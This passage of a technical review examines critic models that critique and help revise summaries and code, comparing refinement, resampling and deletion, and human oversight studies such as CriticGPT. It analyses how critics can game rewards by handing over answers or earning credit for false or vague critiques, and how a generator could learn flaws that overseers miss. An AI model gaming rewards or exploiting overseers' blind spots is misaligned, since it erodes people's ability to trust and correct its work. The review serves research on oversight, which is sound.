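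The benefits were smaller with a stronger generator. When the 7-billion-parameter critic critiqued Qwen2.5-72B's answers, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.3% on MATH-500 and from 21.4% to 23.5% on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions that the critic had not trained on. The other trained critics gave correct verdicts on only 21–23% of TheoremQA answers, about what they would score by approving every answer. This suggests that they had stopped detecting errors on unfamiliar problems. Critique-RL's critic reached 46.6%, but rejecting every answer would have scored nearly 79%.

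One of the experiments used news summaries, and a reward model, trained to predict people's preferences, replaced the answer key. The average score was 19.69 for the original summaries, 19.94 after advice from an untrained critic and 20.81 after advice from the trained one. Because the same reward model was used for both training and final scoring, some of the gain could come from the critic learning what that model scores highly. Like the RCO results, these scores measure general quality, so they don't show whether the summaries became more accurate.

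### Using critiques to train the generator

A critic can also be used before deployment. In the second half of their study, Jin and colleagues used a weak critic's feedback to train the strong generator, a method they call on-policy critique distillation.

The generator writes eight answers to each question, the weak model criticises them, and the generator revises each one. The program keeps a critique if the revised answer is right and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. The generator then predicts each token of its original answer both with the critique, as the teacher, and without it, as the student. Training brings the student's predictions closer to the teacher's. The aim is for the generator to answer as if it had already received the critique.

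Jin and colleagues added the relevance check because a correct revision doesn't prove that the critique helped. The generator might have fixed the error anyway, or the original answer might already have been correct. In either case, a generic critique such as "Check your reasoning again" would pass the first test.

On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Both peaks are the highest scores from many checks on the test questions, so they probably overstate the improvement. The experiment also lacks a control in which the generator learns from its own critiques, so it can't show that the weak model's feedback was necessary. In addition, the filter uses the correct answers, which a developer would not have for tasks that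 are too hard to check.

### What the rewards can teach by mistake

A critic that is rewarded when the revision is correct can earn the reward by giving the generator the answer. Xie and colleagues instruct the critic in its prompt not to provide solutions, but it gets the same reward if it does. In maths or programming, such a critic would be solving the problem itself, as the small DeepSeek-R1 critic did. This matters less for summaries, because a fine-grained critique is meant to supply the corrected words, but the refiner might insert a wrong replacement without checking the document.

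The critic can also earn a reward for a false explanation. Suppose it objects to the £40,000 figure in the library summary, although that figure is correct. The refiner rereads the document to check the figure, finds that Ahmed gave the estimate, and corrects the name. The revision is right, so training makes the false objection more likely. Critique-RL's extra reward wouldn't prevent this, because the critic correctly judged that the summary contained an error. A developer who wants people to read the critiques would need to check the explanations separately.

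Training can leave critiques vague for a similar reason. If the refiner fixes an error regardless of the critique's content, "look again" earns the same reward as a precise explanation, so training doesn't favor specific critiques. This is more likely with a strong refiner, and a critic trained alongside one might be of little use to a weaker refiner that needs the details.

Rewards based only on correctness also don't discourage large changes. On a scale where 1 means identical code, programs revised on the CTRL critic's advice had an average similarity of 0.31 to the originals, compared with 0.48 for self-critique. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL timed out, up from 10.5% without revision, although more passed overall. A complete rewrite is acceptable for a program that passes its tests, but a revised summary should keep most of the original's content.

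A critic trained with a model as the judge may learn that judge's biases. Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by using Qwen as the judge in training and GPT-4 in testing. They also trained with other judges, including GPT-4o and the critic's own base model, and the overall scores stayed between 82 and 84 unless the judge was much less accurate than the others. So the critic doesn't seem to depend on one judge's quirks. But changing judges won't reveal a bias they all share, such as favoring longer or more polished text.

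None of these experiments rewarded factual consistency. MiniCheck's score for the revised summary would be an obvious reward, but a critic could raise it by recommending that the refiner delete every doubtful sentence. The reward would also need to measure how much of the original summary is preserved, perhaps with *RARR*'s combined score. The final test would need a different detector or human readers, because the critic would have had thousands of chances during training to learn which phrases raise MiniCheck's score.

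## Comparisons with other repairs and at equal cost

A separate critic adds model calls, and a developer could use those calls in simpler ways. The generator could write the summary again, or write several for the detector to choose from. A program could also delete whatever the detector flags, or a model could replace only the faulty words. A pipeline that beats self-correction might still do worse than one of these.

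### Counting the calls

The table shows what it takes to repair a ten-sentence summary when the detector flags two sentences. It leaves out the call that produced the original summary and assumes that any new summary also has ten sentences.

| Repair | Detector checks | Calls that generate text |
|---|---|---|
| Refine only | 0 | 1 |
| Detect and refine | 10 | 1 |
| Critique and refine | 0 | 11 |
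| Detect, critique and refine | 10 | 3 |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 0 | 6 |
| Write the summary afresh | 0 | 1 |
| Write three new summaries and let the detector choose | 30 | 3 |
| Delete the flagged sentences | 10 | 0 |

MiniCheck's checks cost very little, so most of the expense comes from the generating calls, each of which has to reread the source document.

The full pipeline makes no generating calls if the summary passes, while critique and refine always makes eleven. With GPT-4, the two improved summaries by similar amounts in the experiments by Wadhwa and colleagues, so a detector can be worth having just to reduce the number of calls. The combination that Wan and colleagues recommend requires much more computation. If it critiques flagged sentences one at a time, it needs at least 32 calls to large models: 20 verdicts, four critiques, two revisions and six votes.

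### Summaries that have gone out of date

*Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) compared DCR with several other methods on summaries that later information had made out of date. The sources were 1,500 conversations from the DialogSum collection and 500 synthetic news timelines, called StreamSum, in which later reports correct earlier ones. Llama 3 8B summarised the first half of each source, and each method then had to revise the summary to match the whole source.

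Their own method doesn't write a critique. It works like this:

1. A detector reads the full source and the old summary, and scores each token for how likely it is to need changing.
2. The program replaces the highest-scoring tokens with blanks, usually 8 for a conversation and 64 for a news timeline.
3. A masked diffusion model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text using the words on both sides, fills the blanks from the full source. The other words stay as they were.

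One version fills the blanks over 32 steps and favours wording that resembles the source. Faster versions fill them in one step, and one of these was trained on DCR's revisions. On DialogSum, every version repaired only the quarter of summaries that the detector ranked as most in need of repair.

The table gives each summary's AlignScore against the full source, the share of the old text kept (100% minus the normalised edit distance), and the extra seconds per summary.

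| Method | DialogSum score | Text kept | Seconds | StreamSum score | Text kept | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old summary | 0.851 | 100% | – | 0.543 | 100% | – |
| DCR | 0.865 | 87% | 2.8 | 0.717 | 73% | 9.5 |
| Fill blanks, 32 steps | 0.879 | 91% | 0.9 | 0.690 | 69% | 7.7 |
| Fill blanks, one step | 0.847 | 98% | 0.04 | 0.635 | 64% | 0.3 |
| One step, trained on DCR's revisions | 0.852 | 99% | 0.04 | 0.638 | 68% | 0.4 |
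| The same, many tries in DCR's time | 0.866 | – | 2.7 | 0.784 | – | 9.3 |
| Write afresh | 0.826 | 23% | 3.7 | 0.860 | 13% | 7.7 |

On StreamSum, writing a new summary scored far higher than DCR and took less time. On DialogSum, the new summaries scored lower than the old ones, but this reflects a limitation of AlignScore more than a fault in the new summaries. A summary of the first half of a conversation can be fully supported while leaving out everything that happened later. GPT-5.6 Terra rated the DialogSum summaries from 0 to 2 on how well they included the later information. The old summaries averaged 0.01, the 32-step repairs 0.54 and the new summaries 1.96.

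The 32-step method beat DCR on DialogSum only when it left most summaries unchanged. When it repaired all of them, its score fell to 0.858, below DCR's.

### Choosing by the score that judges the result

Zou and colleagues matched only the version with many tries to DCR's running time. It makes as many one-step repairs as fit into DCR's measured average running time and keeps the one with the highest AlignScore. On StreamSum this raised the score from 0.638 to 0.784, compared with 0.717 for DCR.

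However, the program selects the attempt with the highest AlignScore, and AlignScore is also the evaluation metric. The program made about 28 attempts per StreamSum summary. If all 28 were equally faithful and AlignScore's errors were random, the highest score would lie about two standard deviations above the average. Errors with a standard deviation of only 0.07 would then produce the whole gain.

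Two measures that weren't used to choose the repairs hardly changed. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 0.246 to 0.248. BLEURT, which estimates similarity in meaning to the reference, stayed at about 0.35, while DCR scored 0.49. The comparison also gave DCR only one attempt. A fairer version would let both methods choose among several revisions, then score the results with a measure that wasn't used for choosing. Zou and colleagues don't report how much of the old text the chosen repairs kept.

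### Repairing a summary of the full source

Developers more often need to repair a summary whose writer had the whole source. Zou and colleagues also tested this case by applying each method to freshly written summaries. On DialogSum, DCR raised the score from 0.826 to 0.838 in 5.0 seconds, and the 32-step method raised it to 0.836 in 10.5 seconds. On StreamSum, both raised it from 0.860 to about 0.863 or 0.864, but DCR took 0.8 seconds and the 32-step method took 7.6. DCR was about as good and much faster in the setting it was designed for, although neither method improved the summaries much.

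These results also suggest that if nobody needs to keep an outdated summary, it is better to write a new one than to repair it. Writing a new StreamSum summary and then running DCR took 8.5 seconds in total and scored 0.863, while running DCR on the old summary took 9.5 seconds and scored 0.717.

Sometimes a new summary is not an option because people may already have read, edited or approved the old one and need to see what has changed. Wadhwa and colleagues add that a text can be expensive to produce, or may meet other requirements that a second attempt would miss. They treat the original as given for these reasons and don't compare DCR with resampling. If Eastmere council had approved the wording of its library summary, changing "Price" to "Ahmed" would be easy to check, while a new summary would need fresh approval.

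### Editing the marked words without a critique

If a detector marks the faulty words, a model may be able to replace them without an explanation. Zou and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B fill the same blanks in the DialogSum summaries as their diffusion model. Llama raised AlignScore from 0.851 to 0.862 in 2.5 seconds, close to DCR's 0.865 in 2.8 seconds. The two methods used different detectors and different versions of Llama, so the comparison doesn't show how much the critique adds.

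Llama's edits appeared to improve the summaries on one automatic measure but to damage them seriously on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 56% of the summaries fully supported before editing, 21% after Llama filled the blanks, and 64% after the diffusion model did. These ratings seem to cover only the summaries selected for repair, since editing a quarter of all summaries could not cause a 35-point fall.

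The detector's choice of which words to blank out accounted for only about a fifth of the improvement. On the same summaries, the diffusion model reached 0.879 when the detector chose the blanks and 0.873 when they were random. Much of the rest of the improvement probably came from selecting the summaries most in need of repair and steering the wording towards the source.

Location was more useful in an experiment with GPT-4 as the editor. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) compares editors given the faulty words, the type of error or both. It reports that human judges found 191 of 292 edited summaries consistent when the editor was given only the words, 160 when it was given only the type and 203 when it was given both.

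### Deleting unsupported text

Deletion takes the least compute of any repair and can't insert a wrong replacement. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 sentences are faulty, and the detector has a detection rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. Deleting every flagged sentence removes 70 faulty sentences and 180 sound ones. Of the 750 that remain, 30 are faulty, or 4%. The three-step pipeline leaves about 6% faulty if the refiner damages a tenth of the sound sentences it receives. Deletion therefore produces more consistent text, but it removes a fifth of the sound sentences.

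Deletion would still be a useful baseline, but Wadhwa and colleagues did not include it. A gentler version deletes only the unsupported words, but in the library summary, cutting "Councillor Price" would leave a sentence without a subject. The 2025 post-editing study compared its editors with CompEdit, an editor of this kind that compresses the summary, and found that CompEdit had a relatively low success rate.

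### Sampling several summaries

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that generating more samples makes a good one more likely but doesn't ensure that the program selects it. For a maths problem, the program can take the most common answer, but summaries are rarely identical, so a detector or another scorer has to choose among them.

A rough calculation shows how this might compare with DCR. Suppose summaries have three sentences and 37% contain one faulty sentence, about the rate in the *TofuEval* interviews. The detector flags 64% of faulty sentences and 18% of sound ones, the rates estimated earlier for MiniCheck. If a program writes three independent summaries and picks one that passes, or any of them if none passes, the chosen summary is consistent 74% of the time. Even with unlimited attempts, this would rise only to 80%, because some faulty summaries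 pass.

Suppose DCR uses the same detector, repairs 56% of faulty sentences and damages 10% of the sound ones it flags. It would make 80% of summaries consistent, using an average of 2.3 generating calls, including the first draft. If it damaged about 24% of the sound sentences it flags, it would do no better than choosing among three summaries. In practice, those three summaries would share some errors, which would favour DCR unless its critic shared them too.

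Most tests of resampling against refinement use maths problems. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven model calls, including the first answer, so *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) argues that the fair comparison is with the most common of seven independent answers. The paper found that repeated sampling beat Self-Refine and Reflexion for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters when the methods used the same number of tokens.

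Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, found a more favourable result for refinement, but they did not compare the methods at equal compute. They had a model write eight solutions to a maths problem and put each solution through four rounds of continuing, criticising and correcting its own work. The program then took the most common answer. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 29.4% with an ordinary vote to 58.0% with this method. The maths-trained Qwen2.5 7B improved from 79.0% to 81.6%.

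The ordinary vote used eight calls, while the refined one used 104. Bilal and colleagues state that they held the number of solutions constant, not the total computation, so the results don't show what a vote among many more solutions would have achieved. Without the critique, the smaller model still reached 55.6% and the larger one 80.4%, so most of the smaller model's gain came from continuing and rewriting its solutions. The critique added 2.4 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger one, but required 32 more calls.

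Refinement can also save computation if it stops early. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop revising. On one set of competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.0% this way. A vote among 20 of its answers scored 90.6% but used almost five times as many tokens. On another set, *CoRefine* trailed the vote by 4.6 points. A closer comparison would be with a vote among about four answers, which should use roughly as many tokens.

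### Detector-guided revision of clinical summaries

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had Llama 3.1 8B write hospital discharge instructions from clinical notes and then revise them. A detector marked unsupported content, Llama revised its text, and these steps repeated until the detector found nothing more or the rounds ran out. They tried two detectors: MedCAT, which compares the medical concepts in the notes and the instructions, and a prompted model that uses a list of error types called MedAlign.

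Llama was also trained on pairs of an original and its revision, which made it more likely to produce text like the revision. The trained model then wrote its instructions in one call. Clinicians counted the errors without knowing which version they were reading.

| Version | Unsupported content | Contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Self-correction without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
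| Revision with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Trained on revisions made with MedCAT | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Trained on texts by clinicians | 50 | 7 | 57 |

Self-correction removed most of the contradictions but added more unsupported content than it removed contradictions. Using a detector limited the added unsupported content. Training on the revised versions gave the lowest total of contradictions and unsupported content. All of that improvement came from reducing unsupported content, since the number of contradictions stayed at eight.

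The counts are small. If errors occur independently, chance could easily explain the difference between 29 and 22, but could only barely explain the drop to 15. The totals also aren't adjusted for length, and shorter instructions have less room for errors.

Seethakantha and colleagues did not compare revision with another method, such as choosing among several drafts, using the same amount of compute. If the generator is trained on the revised summaries, though, detection and revision only have to run before deployment. A developer who can retrain the generator may therefore get more from a detector by using it to make training data than by running it on every summary. The experiment has no separate critic, so it can't show whether written critiques would have produced better revisions for training.

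Removing a critic from a system often removes later rounds of revision as well. *RESUM* (Sonali, Varshney and Ekbal, 2026) describes a meeting summarisation system in which a critic can send a draft back for revision up to three times. Without the critic, ROUGE-L fell from 0.38 to 0.33, but the system also did less work. The result is also doubtful because the paper's main results give the full system's ROUGE-L as 0.33.

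### Several verifiers for news summaries

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) uses different models for checking and rewriting. Qwen-Plus splits a news summary into claims. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat then rate how strongly the evidence contradicts each claim. If their average rating is above 0.5, Qwen-Plus plans a correction and edits the summary. The process can run three times.

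On 100 summaries, 57 of them with a planted error, the system raised the average factuality score from 81 to 82 out of 100. For the faulty summaries, the average rose from 67 to 69. The system took about a minute per summary and could need tens of model calls. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen-Plus, the system made no edits.

Xie and Ni report a larger advantage over two versions of *RARR*, but the comparison isn't sound. They took the *RARR* scores, 60 and 67, from another paper, and both are lower than the score for making no corrections. They also didn't compare their method with any other at equal cost. Qwen-Plus also produced the factuality scores, although the gains were similarly small when measured with a separate model that checks whether one text implies another.

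Three human judges rated 50 pairs of summaries and found a bigger difference, with average reliability rising from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. A gain that large is hard to reconcile with a system that changed only a small fraction of the summaries. If it had edited one in ten, the edited summaries would have needed to gain an average of 3.6 points on a scale that spans only four.

The verifiers' evidence included the first 2,000 characters of the article and results from Wikipedia and web searches. They could therefore object to a claim that the article supports, or lack evidence for a claim that appears near the end of the article. Adding verifiers won't solve either problem if they all receive the same evidence.

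## Studies with human readers and editors

A critique can go to a person instead of a refiner. People can check a critique against the source and reject it, but they may also believe a false one or stop looking for errors elsewhere. Studies with people can measure these effects, and these studies depend less on automatic scores that use the same criteria for errors as a model.

### Finding flaws in summaries

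In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested whether critiques help people find flaws. They trained one language model to summarise what a passage says about a topic, criticise such summaries and revise them, so it was not a separate critic when it criticised its own summaries.

Labellers wrote down every flaw they could find in a summary, with the passage available. Some labellers also saw up to eight critiques written by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people doing the task honestly, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. The people who hid the flaws later judged whether the labellers had found them and whether the labellers' other criticisms were valid.

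Labellers found about 50% more flaws with the model's help. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries whose hidden flaw labellers found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
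| Share of those criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Even with help, labellers missed the hidden flaw more than half the time. The share of criticisms that were valid barely changed, but the total rose, so the number of invalid criticisms per summary must have risen, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Most of the extra flaws were minor, and the largest increase was in complaints that a summary left something out. Complaints about accuracy rose only modestly, so the experiment is weaker evidence about factual consistency than about quality in general. Labellers took slightly longer with the help, mainly because they had more flaws to write down.

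Finding more flaws may not help people judge answers more accurately. Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to compare answers and measured their accuracy against the combined judgement of five people. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, but the gains from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from noise.

### Revising with and without a critique

Saunders and colleagues also had the model revise its own summaries, either directly or using one of its own critiques. They kept a revision only if the same model rated it higher than the original.

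For large models, both kinds of revision beat the original summaries. Revision with a critique beat direct revision only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Small models gained little or nothing from either method and did especially badly when forced to accept a revision based on a critique.

Choosing among critiques takes extra computation, which direct revision can also use. Generating eight direct revisions and keeping the one the model judged best worked at least about as well as revising from a chosen critique, and possibly better. The results were noisy, but they are consistent with the later maths experiments, in which much of the apparent benefit of critique came from extra attempts.

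### Recognising a flaw without naming it

A model may give the library summary a low score because of "Councillor Price" and still fail to produce a critique that identifies the error. Saunders and colleagues designed a way to compare, on one scale, how well a model generates answers, discriminates between good and bad ones, and critiques them.

- **Generation (G)** is the average quality of one answer.
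- **Discrimination (D)** is the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own verdicts.
- **Critique (C)** is the quality of the better of two answers when the model criticises both and a person judges how valid and severe each critique is. The answer with the less severe valid criticism wins.

D − G, a version of the generation-verification gap, measures the gain from the model's own judgement. C − G measures how much a person could improve the model's output by reading its critiques. If D is greater than C, the model's verdicts contain useful information that its critiques do not.

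One way to measure quality is the share of comparisons that the chosen answer wins against an ordinary one. On this measure G is 50%, and a judge that always picks the better of two answers can score at most 75%. It scores 75% if the ordinary answer is picked at random from the same pair, because half the comparisons then match an answer against itself, which counts as half a win, and the judge's choice wins the other half.

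For summaries, models were better at detecting flawed answers (D) than at pointing out the flaws (C), and the gap did not shrink as models got larger. The same model had learned all three tasks, so differences between separate models can't explain the gap. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques.

One possible reason is that a verdict can rest on many weak signs that are hard to explain, much as people recognise a cat in a photograph without being able to say why it isn't a dog. A model may also recognise a careless labeller's writing style and predict a flaw without having found one. The verdict would then be useful, but the model would have no specific flaw to report.

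The gap also depends on the task. It was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions, where choosing by critiques worked better. The researchers suspect this is partly because the method for measuring C checks each critique against the truth, so a model can benefit from a critique it has little confidence in.

This is a reason to keep a detector's score even when a critic can't explain it, because a human editor could reread the flagged sentence and find the error without a critique. This also fits with Xi and colleagues later having to reward verdicts and useful feedback separately.

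### Human feedback on inconsistent summaries

*On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022) introduces DeFacto, a dataset of human feedback on the factual consistency of news summaries. Paid online workers checked 2,561 summaries by PEGASUS, an older summarisation model. For each summary with an error, the worker explained the problem, chose a sentence from the article as evidence, wrote instructions for fixing the summary and edited it. Unlike *TofuEval*, DeFacto therefore includes corrected summaries.

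The workers found errors in 71% of the summaries. When three workers judged the same 100 summaries, their agreement on whether a summary had any error was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Liu and colleagues trained T0pp, a model with 11 billion parameters, to edit the faulty summaries using different kinds of feedback. The table gives two automatic consistency scores, DAE and QAFactEval, and the word overlap with the human edit. Except in the first and last rows, the model also received the article and the original summary.

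| Feedback to the editor | DAE | QAFactEval | Overlap with human edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary, no edit | 0.704 | 1.837 | 76.0 |
| None | 0.835 | 2.248 | 77.0 |
| Human explanation | 0.899 | 2.437 | 81.8 |
| Human instructions | 0.904 | 2.470 | 88.7 |
| Both | 0.911 | 2.465 | 89.2 |
| Instructions from a trained T0pp critic | 0.859 | 2.296 | 75.1 |
| Instructions from GPT-4 | 0.860 | 2.604 | 63.6 |
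| The human edit itself | 0.905 | 2.550 | 100 |

An explanation improved consistency almost as much as instructions did. This helps separate the effect of an explanation from that of a suggested fix, which Wadhwa and colleagues added to their critiques at the same time. Knowing what is wrong may be enough when the article contains the correction or the editor only has to delete an unsupported detail. Instructions brought the text closer to the human edit, as expected, since the same worker wrote the instructions and the edit.

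People also judged 100 of the summaries that T0pp had edited using human instructions. By majority vote, 97% were more consistent than the originals and 91% followed the instructions.

The trained critic's instructions helped the editor only about a third as much as human instructions when measured by DAE, and about a fifth as much when measured by QAFactEval. Human judges found 39% of the critic's instructions useful for correcting the error and another 31% partly useful. Only 24% were equivalent to the human instructions, because there is often more than one way to fix a summary.

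Summaries edited with GPT-4's instructions scored higher on QAFactEval than the human-edited summaries but shared far fewer words with them. GPT-4 may have proposed larger changes than necessary. GPT-3.5 replied that no edit was needed for 23.9% of the summaries, although its prompt asked for instructions to correct an inconsistent summary.

Liu and colleagues also trained a single model to write both the feedback and the edited summary. When its feedback took the form of instructions, it had a DAE score of 0.804, below the 0.859 of the separate critic and editor. When it wrote an explanation instead, it scored 0.867, slightly above the two-model version. The researchers did not test a separate critic that wrote explanations, so the comparison doesn't favour either arrangement overall.

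In these editing and critique tests, human workers had already selected the faulty summaries, so the models never had to handle a summary wrongly flagged as faulty. The human feedback also came from people who knew how they wanted to correct the text. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) similarly requires people who criticise video captions to write critiques that lead a model to the final caption, so they have to find every error and say how to fix it.

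### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, on human ratings. CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 family and started from the same checkpoint as the version of ChatGPT they compared it with. Most of its training data came from code with deliberately inserted bugs.

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT and describes it. The contractor is asked to check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
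2. The contractor compares three model-written critiques and the bug description, and rates them for catching the bug, missing serious problems, inventing problems and raising trivial ones.
3. A reward model learns to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
5. When the critic is in use, a program generates 28 candidate critiques and chooses one by its reward score plus a bonus for each passage it comments on.

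A larger bonus produces longer critiques that report more real bugs but also more nonexistent ones. McAleese and colleagues did not determine which balance would be best for training a model.

The bugs inserted into the code gave raters a known error to look for. Raters agreed more often about critiques of this code than about critiques of unaltered code. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on automatic evaluations.

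CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code on their own. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the relevant software library. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without CriticGPT's special training would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match it.

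"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also tested CriticGPT on naturally occurring bugs that a person had already caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to a contractor's in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. They preferred critiques by contractors working with CriticGPT to those by contractors working alone in 60.4%.

Pairing a person with the critic did not make the critiques more comprehensive. It did reduce the number of invented and trivial problems, although contractors working alone still produced the fewest. Usage records help explain this. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, so in effect they filtered out false alarms and relied on the model to find most of the problems.

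CriticGPT also found problems in tasks other than code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique lowered the rating substantially. Second reviewers who saw no critiques gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the examples first rated flawless. This comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers, because CriticGPT had also selected the examples most likely to be faulty. Convincing but false critiques could also have lowered some ratings.

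Unlike the summarisation model, CriticGPT sometimes did better than a discriminator. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to tell whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A critic can therefore find errors that a discriminator misses, and a detector placed in front of a good critic may stop errors from reaching it, as MiniCheck did with GPT-4.

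### Critics in everyday code review

Reviewers at work have less time than contractors in a study, and no one tells them where the bugs are. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code with or without an automated review to start from. Those who had one adopted, on average, 89% of the issues the model raised. They also concentrated on the parts of the code it had commented on, and checking its comments took enough time that they saved none overall.

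Detect-critique-refine is similarly weak when the detector misses an error. A person could still find the error, but may not if the critic has already directed their attention elsewhere. In a field experiment at a Swedish company, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred to start from an AI-written review, but their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

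Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that OpenAI runs on every proposed code change inside the company. As of October 2025, it also handled more than 100,000 external changes a day. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole codebase and run programs. The researchers accept that it will miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They express the value of a comment as

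value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a correct comment on a program saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes five more, then a comment is worth showing when it has more than about a 15% chance of being right. For a summary, correcting an error might save only two minutes, while checking takes one and a false alarm wastes another, so a critique has to be right more than 67% of the time. With these invented times, an editor would lose time by checking every sentence that MiniCheck flags, because only 54% of those on *TofuEval* contained errors. The same detector may still be useful for selecting sentences to send to a refiner model, since that doesn't take up an editor's time.

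Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding model, and 53% for changes written by people. A code change doesn't prove that the comment was right, and an ignored comment may still have identified a real bug. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer later bug fixes, but give no figures or control group.

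Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model trained for different tasks, so they could share blind spots. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computation, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on code written by people. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both so far. But the test includes only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it would leave out any bug that Codex, the reviewer and the developers all missed.

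### When a critique misleads its reader

An explanation makes an error easier to fix, but it can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave people different kinds of help with fact-checking. When they saw the assistant's verdict with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unassisted people on the cases the assistant got wrong. Debates and plain search results did not cause this problem, but they also didn't help when the assistant was right, so people may have ignored them.

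*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the same concern about critiques that give people the answer with a persuasive explanation. In the library example, an editor who reads that "Councillor Price" should be "Councillor Ahmed" can accept the correction without opening the report. If the critique also quotes the sentence from the report, the editor can check the correction quickly, but still has to check it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) includes two studies of people overseeing an AI system that was usually right, and it found that giving them meaningful help was hard.

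### Overseeing work that people cannot fully check

Scalable oversight is the broader problem of helping people judge a model's work when they can't reliably do so alone. Developers often train models on human ratings, so if raters miss a type of flaw, training can reward outputs that contain it. A critique could help because confirming a specific flaw is often easier than finding it. For example, someone reading a summary of 300 pages of council minutes can confirm a misattributed estimate by looking at the page cited in the critique.

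A reader can check a reported error more easily than confirm that a summary has none. If the critic reports nothing, the reader has no page to check, whether the critic found no flaw or found one and failed to describe it. The gap between discrimination (recognising flaws) and critique (explaining them) therefore matters for oversight. A generator trained on ratings from people who use a critic could learn to produce flaws that the critic recognises but doesn't explain, as well as those it doesn't recognise.

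McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one right and one wrong, and 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. Critiques from an early model did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers had generated many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique of each solution, and they suspect that the critic needed more computation. This result and the earlier comparison experiment by Saunders and colleagues are reasons not to treat a longer list of flaws as proof of better judgement.

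Neither team trained a new generator on ratings made with a critic's help. McAleese and colleagues considered that experiment too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data. They note that a critic could introduce consistent biases into the ratings, which might make the trained model worse.

These studies also don't establish whether the overseer's critic should be a different model from the generator. Saunders and colleagues used the generator as the critic. CriticGPT and ChatGPT began with the same weights, so CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT came from its training. Jin and colleagues tested weaker critics that guided stronger models, but did not use people as judges. To answer the question for summaries, researchers could give editors a long document and critiques of its summary from either the generator or a different model of similar ability, then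 count the errors the editors corrected, missed and introduced.
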